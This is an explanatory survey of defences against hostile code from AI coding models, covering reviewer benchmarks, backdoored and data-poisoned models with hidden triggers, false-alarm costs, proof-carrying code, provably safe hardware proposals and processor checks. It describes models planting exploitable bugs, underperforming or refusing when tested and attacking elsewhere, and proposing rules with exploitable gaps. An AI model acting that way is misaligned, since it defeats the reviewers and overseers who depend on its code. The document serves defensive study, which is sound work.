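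On a set of 31 cases that included the 19 from project histories, a commercial reviewer, CodeRabbit, blocked 24 changes but identified the actual flaw in only 16. One of the 31 changes let users of one project reach another project's data. A reviewer blocked it because of an unrelated problem with how the program displayed secrets, and fixing that problem would have left the serious flaw in place. CodeRabbit identified 16 of the 24 flaws that had evidence in the changed files, but none of the seven that required reading other files. PRGuard, running on DeepSeek, identified 22 of the 31 flaws, although PRGuard had originally discovered 12 of the 31. The static analyser CodeQL had rules that applied to 21 of the cases but found none of the flaws.

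### Finding planted harm

To test whether a tool can detect planted harmful code, researchers have to plant it themselves. For *STELP*, Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) had the model Llama 3.3 insert dangerous code into 164 short, safe Python exercises. Human annotators removed the faulty results, leaving 470 unsafe samples. CodeShield, a static analyser from Meta, blocked 68% of the unsafe samples and 7% of the safe ones.

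STELP blocked all 470 unsafe samples and only 1.9% of the safe ones, about three programs. It allows only the operations on a list and stops programs that run too long. The mathematical results support this kind of cautious check. But Shinde and colleagues wrote the list by finding the fewest permissions the safe exercises needed, then tested it on the same exercises. Real programs often need files and network connections, and a list that allowed those would also permit more harmful actions. Many of the unsafe samples were also ordinary mistakes, such as endless loops, with no sign of hostile intent.

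A compiled program is harder to examine than its source code, because compiling discards most of the names and structure that help a reader. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could detect backdoors planted by hand in copies of four open-source network programs. The agents received the compiled files and tools for analysing them, and in most tasks they had to identify the function containing the backdoor. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 49% of the time. Across the models, 28% of attempts on clean files produced a false alarm.

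In one of the missed cases, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran a system command. It classified the function as a legitimate feature because the original program also runs scripts, and it never checked where the command came from. The command came from a network message that anyone able to reach the server could have sent. The operation was normal for that program, so the agent could recognise the harm only by tracing who controlled the command.

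A later results table for the same benchmark, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, covers 26 models and 33 tasks. One version of GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview found 49% with a false-alarm rate of 17%. With so few tasks, the absence of false alarms is weak evidence that the true rate is near zero. Even if all 33 tasks had been clean files, a detector that wrongly flags nearly 9% of clean files would have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of them. These models date from early 2026 or before, and current ones would probably find more backdoors.

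Yang and colleagues tested newer reviewers on a larger and more difficult set. Six AI attackers planted 1,088 exploitable bugs in maintenance work on 14 open-source C and C++ libraries. Each bug let the library read or write memory it should not, and each came with an input that made the library crash. A reviewing agent had to find and repair the bug without seeing that input. The researchers counted a bug as caught only if the input no longer crashed the repaired library. Sonnet 5 caught 85% of the bugs, Opus 4.8 88% and GPT-6-Sol 91%. All three missed the same 28 bugs, under 3% of the total.

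This is a large change from the inconsistent answers that Ullah and colleagues recorded, though the two tests are too different to compare directly. The reviewers' diagnoses remain a weak point. When GPT-6-Sol missed a bug, it had usually rejected the change but repaired the wrong code. Running code seemed to help. In one group of attacks, Opus 4.8 caught about 70% when it only read the change and 94% when it also built or ran the code. The project's existing tests gave little protection, and they passed in most of the missed cases where a reviewer ran them. Yang and colleagues did not measure how often the reviewers rejected benign changes, so the detection rates alone cannot establish how well the reviewers told benign code from hostile code.

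*Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues at the software company Datadog, describes a language-model reviewer that checks nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. Datadog first described the system in 2025, according to a later company post. The test set contained hundreds of changes: real attacks, attacks simulated by people and models, and benign changes from Datadog's own projects. The system's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on hostile and benign changes, was above 93.5%. Because the success rate on benign changes cannot exceed 100%, the system must have detected at least 87% of the hostile changes.

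Lamb and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 0.03%, down from more than 10% in early prototypes. A few hundred test cases cannot establish a rate that low, so the figure presumably comes from the months in which the system ran on live changes while engineers checked every alarm. Those checks can show how many alarms were false, but not how many hostile changes the system missed. Part of the improvement came from telling the system to disregard patterns that had caused false alarms before, such as demonstration environments. Each exclusion saves reviewers' time but makes the system less likely to notice an attack that fits the excluded pattern.

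### Tampered models

Two studies of tampered models suggest that testing a model once and then trusting its code would be unsafe. The 2024 CodeBreaker study, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Subverting LLM Coders* (2024), showed that someone who tampers with a code-completion model's training data can make it suggest vulnerable code that strong vulnerability detectors fail to flag. CodeBreaker predates the reviewing agents that Yang and colleagues tested, and those agents might catch some of what the earlier detectors missed.

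In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a demonstration published by the security company AISLE in 2026, Mada tampered with five open-weight coding models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. Anyone can download and alter the weights of such models. Mada then gave each model 941 repair tasks. In all 613 tasks involving Linux kernel code, every model repaired the flaw correctly and added a harmless marker line. No model added the line in the other 328 tasks.

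A buyer who tested one of these models only on web applications would have found nothing wrong, however many tests they ran. A program with a hidden trigger poses the same difficulty, but a tester can read the program's branches, and nobody can yet read a model's weights that way. Mada recommends checking where a model came from and examining its internal activity as well as its output. AISLE sells security software for companies that run their own models, so it has a commercial interest in the warning.

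The demonstration shows that a model's clean output on some tasks is poor evidence about its output on others. It doesn't show that a reviewer would miss a real backdoor from such a model, because the marker was a conspicuous line that any attentive reader would question. Checking each change as it arrives is still worth doing, since a tampered model has to put the harm into code that a reviewer can examine.

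### What false alarms cost

Suppose that a project receives 10,000 changes and that ten of them are hostile. A detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, which is better than most of the measured results. The expected numbers are:

- hostile changes flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- benign changes flagged: 9,990 × 0.02 = 199.8
- total alarms: about 209

Only 9 or 10 of the 209 flagged changes, about 4.5%, are hostile. The detector rarely errs on any one benign change, but there are 999 benign changes for every hostile one. Dolan-Gavitt (2025) explains this base-rate effect in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* using a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

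The same calculation for some of the measured detectors gives these results:

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms per 10,000 changes | Hostile changes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 95% | 2% | 209 | 9 or 10 |
| CodeShield, tested by Shinde and colleagues | 68% | 7% | 706 | 7 |
| PRGuard on DeepSeek, tested by Chen and colleagues | 78% | 8% | 807 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, tested by Quesma | 49% | 17% | 1,703 | 5 |
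| Datadog's reviewer, from Lamb and colleagues | At least 87% | 0.03% | 12 | 9 |

These projections are rough. The controls for PRGuard, for example, were security fixes, and everyday changes would probably cause fewer alarms. Datadog reported its own figures, for a system it tuned on its own code. Even so, the false-alarm rate largely determines how much work a detector creates. In the worked example, perfect detection would catch an average of only 0.5 more hostile changes, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would remove about 180 false alarms. Grabowski and colleagues argue that a practical malware detector needs a rate below 0.001%, or fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 clean files.

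*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study in industry, found that a person took about 10 minutes to check one warning from a static analyser, or about 3 minutes with a language model's explanation. At those speeds, a company with Datadog's volume would spend about 35 hours a week checking 209 alarms, or about 10 hours with the explanations. Ruling out deliberate harm may take longer than confirming an ordinary bug. The volume of code changes is also growing. Chen and colleagues cite GitHub figures in which monthly commits, or saved sets of changes, rose from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion between April and August 2026.

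Reviewers who find that about 21 of every 22 alarms are false may start to dismiss them quickly. If they wrongly dismiss a quarter of the real ones, the effective detection rate in the example falls from 95% to 71%. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, permanently stopped paying for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. The share of real alarms in the worked example is also below 5%, at 4.5%.

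A second check on each alarm can reduce the burden if it brings new evidence. VirusTotal (2025), a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, reported that the engines had flagged 67 programs in one batch. Its language-model analysis judged 30 of them harmless, and manual review confirmed that those 30 were false alarms from Microsoft's engine. More opinions of the same kind may not help. In *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, even though some had been told to look for reasons to reject the claim.

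### Planted samples and a capable hostile model

A detection rate applies only to the kind of sample it was measured on. Grabowski and colleagues say that their backdoors were not particularly sophisticated and that a skilled analyst could find them fairly easily. The STELP samples were short exercises that an older model had altered. The attackers in CyberDual were far more capable, but their instructions limited them to memory bugs that made a library crash, because the researchers needed a reliable way to score the result. A hostile model would not have that limit and could misuse a permission that the program legitimately holds, without corrupting memory or causing a crash.

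Collections of real attacks have a different gap, since they contain only attacks that somebody discovered. Lamb and colleagues report that their system detected every malicious change in a set of known attacks on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. This is useful evidence that the system can detect similar attacks, but not that it can detect kinds that nobody has noticed. Human reviewers sometimes catch malicious code, and at least one open-source maintainer has rejected some, but these evaluations don't measure how often unaided reviewers would catch it in the same samples.

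Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Yang and colleagues told the attacking models that the task was a benchmark, and Sonnet 5 refused 22% of its chances to attack. They caution that models can deliberately underperform and that the refusal rates apply only to the instructions used in the study. A model with hostile aims of its own might refuse in the test and attack elsewhere, or save its most effective attacks for a real target.

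The attackers in that experiment also had to submit each bug without learning how the reviewers responded to it, whereas a real attacker could try again. If a reviewer catches 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But the reviewer would also catch nine of the ten on average. An operator who suspects that the first caught flaw was planted can investigate and stop the remaining attempts, instead of repairing it as an accident and accepting the next change from the same model.

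## Proposals for processors that run only certified or proven code

The reviewers in those experiments admitted code unless they found something wrong with it, so the flaws they missed got through. A computer could instead refuse to run any code until the supplier has shown that it is acceptable. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested requiring hardware to check every program in this way. He described this as a switch from machines that run anything not known to be malicious to machines that run only what is known to be safe.

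A supplier can offer a signature, which shows that a particular party approved the code, or a proof, which shows that the code obeys a stated rule. Phones and PCs already check signatures when they start up. Few computers check proofs, although researchers demonstrated a practical method in the 1990s.

### Proof-carrying code

A packet filter is a small program that decides which network messages an application receives. It runs fastest inside the kernel, where a single bad write could compromise the machine. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, showed how a kernel could accept such programs from suppliers it had no reason to trust. The method, proof-carrying code, works as follows:

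1. The host publishes a rule, called a safety policy. It might say that a program may write only to memory that the kernel has given it.
2. A component called the condition generator works through the program's instructions and derives a logical statement, the verification condition. If the statement is true, the program obeys the rule.
3. The supplier finds a proof of that statement and sends it with the program.
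4. The host derives the condition again from the program it received. A small checker tests whether each line of the proof follows from earlier lines by a permitted step of logic, and whether the proof ends with the condition. If both tests succeed, the host runs the program.

Suppose that the kernel has given a program an array, `a`, of 64 bytes numbered 0 to 63. The program fills the array with zeros:

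```
i = 0
while i < 64:
    a[i] = 0
    i = i + 1
```

The rule requires 0 ≤ i ≤ 63 at every write. A checker could follow this loop through all 64 rounds, but it could not do that for a loop whose length depends on an input it has not seen. The supplier therefore states an invariant, a fact that holds every time the program reaches the loop's test. Here the invariant is 0 ≤ i ≤ 64. The upper limit is 64 rather than 63 because i reaches 64 just before the loop ends.

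The condition generator turns the invariant into three statements. The invariant must hold at the start, it must guarantee that each write is in bounds, and it must still hold after each round. Together, these statements cover any number of rounds. The table compares the correct loop with one where the programmer typed `i <= 64` by mistake.

| What the proof must establish | Correct loop, i < 64 | Faulty loop, i ≤ 64 |
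|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ i ≤ 64 at the start | True, since i = 0 | True, since i = 0 |
| If 0 ≤ i ≤ 64 and the loop continues, then 0 ≤ i ≤ 63 | True | False when i = 64 |
| If 0 ≤ i ≤ 64 and the loop continues, then 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ 64 | True | False when i = 64 |

The faulty loop writes a 65th byte, just past the end of the array, where the program or the kernel may keep something important. A dishonest supplier cannot prove the loop safe by choosing a different invariant, because any invariant that holds at 0 and still holds after each round must allow i to reach 64, where the loop writes out of bounds. For example, claiming 0 ≤ i ≤ 65 makes the third statement true, but the second still fails at 64. Claiming 0 ≤ i ≤ 63 makes the second true, but the third fails, because a round that starts at 63 ends at 64.

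The host therefore doesn't need to trust the supplier's invariant or know how the supplier found the proof. The check also works if someone alters the program on the way, because the host derives the condition from the altered version. If the old proof still fits, that version obeys the rule too. Necula stresses in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the host can check the proof without cryptography and without consulting anyone else.

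The host must trust the rule, the condition generator, the checker and their description of what each processor instruction does. Later designs moved that description out of the generator and into the rule, which left less software to trust but made the proofs more complicated.

Necula and Lee wrote several packet filters by hand in the machine language of the DEC Alpha processor. Checking each filter's proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran with no further checks. Their filters were faster than versions that relied on run-time checks or a safe programming language. This is good evidence that checking a proof can take little time, but packet filters are tiny and two experts prepared these. Russell acknowledged in 2023 that the technique had not been widely adopted.

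### What a signature establishes

To sign a program, a supplier computes a short fingerprint of the program's bits and transforms the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the program and that no bit of it has changed since.

Secure boot applies this check when a computer starts. Code built into the machine verifies the signature on the first program it loads, that program verifies the next, and so on up to the kernel, which may then verify its drivers. The public key, or a fingerprint of it, is stored where ordinary software cannot rewrite it. Code signing extends the check to applications, and is enforced strictly on some phones but loosely on most PCs. Russell proposed starting with signatures from authorised software producers, because the systems for this already exist.

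Signatures protect well against outsiders who tamper with approved software, but much less against hostile code from an approved source. If a company's build system signs whatever its coding agent produces, it will sign hostile code too. Requiring a trusted member's signature would not have stopped the xz Utils backdoor, because a trusted member of the project planted it. The faulty loop would also pass, since a signature is valid whether or not the signer has read the code.

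An agent can write code faster than people can approve it, and an automatic signer adds no protection unless it examines the code. Most of the snippets an agent writes are scripts, which usually need no signature, even on systems that require one for the interpreter.

### Software that admits only some programs

The host can accept only programs simple enough for it to analyse alone, so that suppliers don't have to write proofs. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier analyses each program this way before it enters the kernel. It follows the possible paths through the program and tracks the range of values that each register could hold. If a memory access might fall outside the permitted bounds, the kernel rejects the program.

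The verifier could follow the 64-byte loop round by round, accept the correct version and reject the faulty one, without needing an invariant from the supplier. But it limits how much work it does, so it rejects long or complicated programs that a supplier might be able to prove safe. It is also kernel software far larger than a proof checker, and Linux developers have fixed mistakes in it that let unsafe programs pass. Even when it works correctly, it can accept a filter that discards the wrong packets. *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) classes the verifier as a check of permission rather than correctness.

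STELP, which blocked all 470 unsafe samples in its developers' own test, applies a similar approach to Python programs. It parses a program into a tree of grammatical parts and checks the tree against a list of permitted constructs, functions and packages. If the tree passes, STELP runs the program one statement at a time, with limits on running time and on calls to outside tools. It offers no proof, and its guarantee holds only if everything on the list is harmless in combination.

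Shinde and colleagues measured the delay on 262 programs. The median was 0.19 milliseconds, but the mean was 4.93 milliseconds because a few programs were delayed much longer, the worst by about half a second. STELP gave the right output on all 361 programs in another test, but the researchers had chosen those programs because they fitted the permitted list, so the result doesn't show how much ordinary Python the list would exclude.

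STELP runs some of its checks only when execution reaches the line concerned. In one example, a program calls two permitted tools, one of which adds a record to a database, and then tries to open a network connection. STELP blocks the connection, but by then the program may already have changed the database. A pure admission check would have rejected the whole program before it ran.

When STELP blocks a program, it also sends the model an explanation of what to change. Llama 3.3 repaired 90.2% of the samples within two attempts. The same explanations would help a hostile model learn what the list permits, which is a serious risk mainly if the list has a gap.

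| Check | What the supplier provides | What passing establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Approval from a key holder | Who approved these exact bits |
| BPF verifier | A program simple enough to analyse | No forbidden memory access, if the verifier is correct |
| STELP | A program within the permitted list | Only listed operations, if the list and the software are correct |
| Proof-carrying code | A program and a proof | The stated rule holds, if the checker and its model of the processor are correct |

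### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending proof-carrying code from small kernel programs to the world's important machines. The aim is to keep control of AI systems more capable than people, including systems that malicious users run. Under the proposal, AI would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as code with proofs, and there would be an agreed global standard for hardware and operating systems that run only such code.

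One proposal uses the term "provably compliant hardware" for a device that provably meets its own formal specification, such as a graphics processor that will not run code without a proof, or an aircraft that will not fly into a building. A "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks a stated condition before it allows an action, and a "meta-contract" governs who may create or change such conditions, for instance by a vote. The strictness of the specification would depend on the risk. These safeguards would apply first to nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then to the graphics processors that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

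The proposal therefore does not focus first on main processors, but the operating systems it describes would apply the same check to programs running on them. The AI may write the code and the proof, but people must write the proof checker. This division makes the proposal suitable for code from a hostile AI, because even a model that can write deceptive code and persuasive explanations cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement. The hardware can also refuse any program that nobody has proved safe, so Rice's theorem does not prevent the scheme from working.

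Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety requires proof. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every situation a set of axioms describes can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states. They conclude that if no proof exists that a computer is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently capable AI may find that way.

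The theorem's conclusion holds for an exact mathematical description of the machine, but gives no assurance about anything the description leaves out. A proof can also exist but be far too long for anyone to find, so a program without a known proof may still be safe. The argument supports treating unproven code with suspicion, but it does not show that proofs of useful size exist for the systems people want to run.

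### Russell's ecosystem

Russell's proposal focuses on chips because he thinks it is essentially impossible to stop dangerous software from spreading when anyone can copy it. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. A government might therefore be able to control which programs new chips will run, even if it cannot control every copy of a program.

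Russell's slides for a talk, *Safe AI*, set out three requirements. Software must carry a certificate or proof of safety, hardware must run only certified software, and software must run only on hardware that checks certification. The third requirement gives customers a reason to buy restricted machines, when they might otherwise prefer unrestricted chips, which run everything. If new versions of popular programs worked only on hardware that checks certification, unrestricted machines would gradually become less useful. Russell told the Senate that software vendors could speed up the change in this way, though he expected it to require a huge effort from governments, industry and users.

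For the arrangement to work, a program needs a way to verify that the machine it runs on performs the checks, because an unrestricted machine could imitate a restricted one. The usual solution is to put a secret key inside each approved chip, which the chip uses to sign a statement about itself. This works only if nobody extracts a key, and it requires someone to decide which chips receive one. Russell's slides don't specify these details.

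### What the circuits would have to do

A processor that enforced either proposal would need to control when data can be executed as instructions. On current designs, the natural place to do this is the execute permission in the page tables. The processor could refuse to fetch instructions from a page until a checker had approved its contents, and then block any changes to the page. It would have to block writes from devices as well as programs, using the IOMMU for the devices.

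To withstand a compromised kernel, the circuits would have to keep the rule, the checker and the record of approved pages somewhere the kernel cannot write. The check could run on a small separate processor with its own memory. Tegmark and Omohundro mention existing examples, such as Apple's Secure Enclave, a protected section of Apple's chips that stores keys.

They argue that the checker can be very simple. The one for Metamath, a public library of machine-checked mathematics, is about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. It checks only whether a proof is valid, and doesn't include a description of what a processor's instructions do, which any proof about a program needs. For a modern processor, with thousands of instruction variants, that description would be much longer than the checker and just as important to get right.

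Tegmark and Omohundro say that checking need not slow programs down much, because the operating system can keep a record of the proofs it has already checked. This works for a program that a million people run unchanged, but not for code that an agent has just written, since each snippet is new. Even so, checking 60 small programs at Necula and Lee's 3 milliseconds each would take less than a fifth of a second, and finding the proofs would take longer.

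Interpreters are harder to accommodate, because a script never becomes a page of executable instructions. The interpreter would need a proof that it runs only scripts that come with proofs. Programs that generate machine instructions while running, such as web browsers, would need a similar proof.

Neither proposal includes a circuit design or a cost estimate. Tegmark and Omohundro's open research problems include a framework for provably compliant hardware, formal models of tamper detection, and chips that inspectors can examine for hidden flaws. *Provably Safe Systems* is best read as a research programme in which only proof checking is well understood.

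### How well AI systems write the proofs

People have proved large programs correct, but it takes a lot of work. Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a formal proof of its properties, as the result of gargantuan human effort. Tools such as Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, automate part of the process, but programmers still have to supply hints in difficult places, including loop invariants like the one in the 64-byte example.

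A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length. If finding a proof takes 40 yes-or-no choices, there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, candidates. Splitting the task into two independent parts of 20 choices each reduces the number to 2²⁰ + 2²⁰, or about 2.1 million. Tegmark and Omohundro expect language models to be good at finding such splits, because competent programmers already divide programs into parts and have an informal reason why each part works.

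Their evidence came from mathematics, where an OpenAI system automatically proved 56.5% of Metamath's theorems in 2020 and one from Meta proved 82.6% in 2022. Both systems are far weaker than the models of 2026, so these results are mainly of historical interest. The figures also don't measure proofs about programs, which involve machine arithmetic, memory layout and specifications that somebody has to write.

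Work on programs has advanced since then. The talk *Provably Safe AI* described an automated method that extracted an addition algorithm from a neural network and rewrote it in Python. A proof in Dafny then established that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The speaker called it a toy example. By 2026, Hu and colleagues could cite systems that generate distributed protocols, which coordinate several computers, together with machine-checked proofs. They also cite several tools from 2025 and 2026 that write proofs for programs in Rust, a language used for operating systems.

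These are much more ambitious targets than packet filters, but the listed successes do not show how often models fail. Processors that ran only proven code would need models to find proofs for nearly all the programs people use, at an acceptable cost. The machine would refuse to run any program for which a model failed to find a proof, so a weak prover would make the computer less useful without making it less safe.

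Code can also come with a specification but no proof. Hu and colleagues mention a generated file system whose developers checked it with tests derived from its specification. Such tests can miss a hidden trigger.

### When the rule does not cover the harm

The proof for the 64-byte loop shows only that the loop's writes stay inside the array. If the array held the only copy of an encryption key, the loop would overwrite the key without breaking the rule. A proof can stop generated code from corrupting the kernel's memory, which would be a large gain, but the code could still delete any file its user can delete.

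In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) accepts that "safe" is too vague to prove and recommends that regulators begin by requiring proofs that a system will not cross certain red lines. He lists copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information relevant to national security, and defaming real people. He treats these limits as minimum conditions and adds that a system meeting all of them could still do harm.

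Even these rules are difficult to state exactly. Whether a sentence defames someone depends on facts about that person, which no analysis of the program can supply. A definition of self-copying would have to exclude Cohen's example of a compiler translating a new version of itself.

Tegmark and Omohundro reply that researchers can start without a definition of harm to humans, because simpler rules would prevent a lot of damage. They consider it quite easy, for example, to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. That rule would stop an outsider who exploits a flaw in the login software, but not a coding agent hijacked by a planted instruction, because the agent already runs with its user's credentials.

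A rule against that attack would have to limit each program to the access its task requires, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. Tegmark and Omohundro raise the open question of whether this principle can be turned into a specification that hardware could require programs to meet. A written grant, like the one in Amazon's L3M system, is only a partial answer because the person who writes it can still allow too much access.

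Tegmark and Omohundro want people to remain responsible for specifications, with advanced AI helping to make sure they leave nothing out. A hostile model cannot get a false proof past the checker, but it could suggest a rule with an omission it could exploit, and the checker would then enforce that rule. People would therefore have to be able to read and understand the final specification without relying on the model that helped to write it.

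### When the proof and the machine differ

Hu and colleagues raise a different objection. They consider generated device drivers whose effects nobody can reverse, written by a generator that may be hostile. In that setting, they argue, safety cannot rest on admission-time proof alone, because the proof depends on four assumptions:

- the generator supplies a checkable proof for every new version of the code
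- the model of the host is complete and correct
- every tool between the proof and the finished program is trustworthy
- the bits that run are the bits that somebody verified

If one of the proof's assumptions is false, they write, the driver can send the device a harmful command while every check still reports success. They propose checking the driver's effects instead of its code.

The first assumption seems less dangerous than the other three, which have a serious possibility of failing silently. A hostile generator may not supply a proof, but a host that requires one will not run the driver. The result is a missing driver, or a delay each time someone generates a new version and has to prove it again.

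A model of the host can leave out physical effects. In some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading certain locations can change bits in neighbouring rows. A proof that a program never writes outside its array assumes that only writes can change memory, which is false on such a chip. The proof also doesn't cover side channels unless the model includes timing. For a driver, the model must also include the device, whose behaviour manufacturers rarely describe completely.

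*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* extends this objection, arguing that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. This is a strong argument against proving that an AI system will never cause a pandemic. It is a weaker argument against proving that a program obeys a rule about which memory it may write to, because engineers designed the processor to follow definite rules and it nearly always does.

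Tegmark and Omohundro respond that researchers should extend formal models to the hardware and put limits on the error in each approximation. To counter attacks in which someone adds a tiny hidden component to a chip during design or manufacture, they recommend protected factories and chips that are easier to inspect. This is the right work, but most of it remains to be done. Until then, a proof about a processor applies only to the processor as documented, which may differ from the physical chip.

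The third assumption matters more for methods that prove properties of source code. If a model proves a property of a program written in Dafny or Rust, a compiler still has to translate the program into machine instructions, and few people use compilers that have been proven correct. A mistake in translation could produce machine code that lacks the property proven for the source. Necula and Lee avoided this problem by attaching the proof to the machine instructions, so the host didn't have to trust a compiler. Such proofs are harder because machine instructions keep less of the program's structure.

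Of these assumptions, hardware could do most to secure the last. If the processor locked each page as soon as the checker approved it, nothing could swap the code afterwards. Software can also lock pages this way, but only while the kernel remains intact.

Hu and colleagues concede that a system verified all the way down to a trusted model of the machine would not need their alternative, but they dispute that anyone will have such a system for generated drivers on ordinary hardware. Their position paper, *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, has no implementation or measurements, so it gives reasons why proofs might fail but does not estimate how often they would.

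### Who would set the standard

Russell prefers proofs to signatures partly because a proof needs no cumbersome licensing authority. An unknown supplier can prove that a program obeys the required rule, and any machine can check the proof. But somebody still has to choose the rule. A rule that is too weak gives false confidence, and one that is too strict excludes useful programs or favours companies that can afford to produce proofs.

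Tegmark and Omohundro compare the arrangement to drug regulation, in which a company must satisfy government experts before it can sell a medicine. Society would agree on the standards, and hardware would enforce them automatically. Meta-contracts would control later changes. This moves the political disagreement into the voting rules but does not settle it. Tegmark and Omohundro also acknowledge that powerful companies may capture the governments meant to regulate them.

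Some of the proposed devices would also concentrate power. In one, a graphics processor works only while it receives a steady supply of digital tokens. If the tokens expire quickly, whoever issues them can shut down every AI system that depends on them. That power might be valuable in an emergency, but an attacker who stole the issuer's keys or a government that wanted to disable a critic's computers could also use it.

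Another objection is that a company that proved everything it ran would probably move more slowly than one that did not. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. It also argues that the approach is uncompetitive as a substitute for generally capable AI.

Proponents answer that a law could remove the disadvantage by applying to everyone. *Provably Safe AI* proposes making it illegal to build general AI without quantitative safety bounds, as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the expense with a world economy of $105 trillion a year and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. That comparison can justify a very large cost if the hardware would prevent the catastrophe.

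A mandate would take years to have much effect, because it would apply to new chips while existing computers continued to run unproven code. An organisation could act sooner on its own machines by requiring a proof, or a verifier's approval, for any generated code it loads into the kernel, and relying on isolation for everything else. Programs in the kernel are often small, and a memory error there does the most damage.

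## Processor checks on memory and control flow, and what measurements show

Processors that require proofs remain a research goal, but ordinary processors already check programs as they run. They can restrict which memory may hold instructions, where execution may jump and which memory each pointer may reach. Engineers designed most of these checks to stop an attacker from using malicious input to take control of a benign program that contains a bug. A hostile program already controls its own instructions and can often change the settings a check relies on.

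The checks still matter for hostile generated code, because the kernel and hypervisor that confine it are themselves honest programs with bugs.

### Which memory may hold code

A processor will execute any numbers it fetches as instructions, even if they arrived as part of a photograph or a message. Write-or-execute protection is a rule that no page of memory may be both writable and executable. If a bug lets an attacker place machine instructions among a program's data, they land in a writable page, and the processor raises an error instead of executing them. The protection adds almost no overhead, because the processor already looks up the page's permissions on every access.

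A program can still add code to itself by writing instructions into a page of memory, then calling the kernel to make that page executable and no longer writable. Web browsers do this to run websites' code quickly. A hostile program can make the same call, but blocking all such calls would slow down browsers and break some other software. It also would not affect a Python script, because the interpreter reads the script as data.

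Kernel-mode code can usually bypass the rule by editing the page tables. Apple's Secure Page Table Monitor, a small component with more privilege than the kernel, prevents this by requiring the kernel to make page-table changes through it. Apple lists the monitor for A15 and later phone chips and M2 and later computer chips.

On every Apple platform except macOS, the monitor also ensures that only signed and trusted code executes, as did an older mechanism that it replaces. Apple exempts macOS because it "is designed to run any code". An iPhone therefore has locked executable memory. A Mac, where a developer is more likely to run a coding agent, does not apply the signature rule, but the monitor still protects its page tables.

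### Where execution may jump

Attackers who cannot insert new instructions can try to misuse a program's existing instructions by corrupting the addresses it jumps to. When one function calls another, the program saves the return address on the stack, a region of memory that also holds temporary data. A write past the end of a temporary array can overwrite the return address.

*Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs*, which Mhassni (2026) wrote for Intel, describes two defences that Intel sells together as Control-Flow Enforcement Technology (CET). The first is a shadow stack, a second copy of the return addresses kept in memory that ordinary writes cannot change. On each return, the processor compares the two copies of the address and raises an error if they differ.

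The second defence covers jumps whose destination the program computes as it runs, such as a call to a function through a stored address. The compiler places a special instruction, called a landing pad, at each legitimate destination, and the processor blocks any such jump that ends elsewhere. Landing pads are less precise than a shadow stack because a corrupted jump can still reach the wrong landing pad.

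Pointer authentication, which Arm designed, protects stored addresses. The processor computes a short code from a pointer and a secret key, places it in the pointer's unused upper bits, and checks it before the program uses the pointer. With 16 spare bits, a random forgery would pass about once in 65,536 (2¹⁶) attempts. *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, an account of Apple's memory protections, dates Apple's first use of the technique to the A12 phone chip in 2018.

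Intel tested shadow stacks against an exploit written by an AI system. Anthropic's Mythos model had found a flaw in the kernel of FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, and the security company Calif used another Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, to produce a working exploit. Intel modified the FreeBSD kernel to use shadow stacks and ran the exploit against it. The exploit worked with CET off, but when CET was on, the kernel halted at the first corrupted return address.

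This was a vendor's test of a single exploit, whose creators had not adapted it to the defence. The test does not measure what share of past flaws CET would have stopped. The halt also means an attacker could still crash the machine. But the test shows that the check can stop a complete AI-written attack on a kernel before anyone repairs the flaw.

Intel has shipped CET since 2020, but operating systems use only parts of it, according to Mhassni:

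| Check | Linux kernel | Linux programs | Windows kernel | Windows programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow stack | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Landing pads | Yes | No | Software equivalent | Software equivalent |

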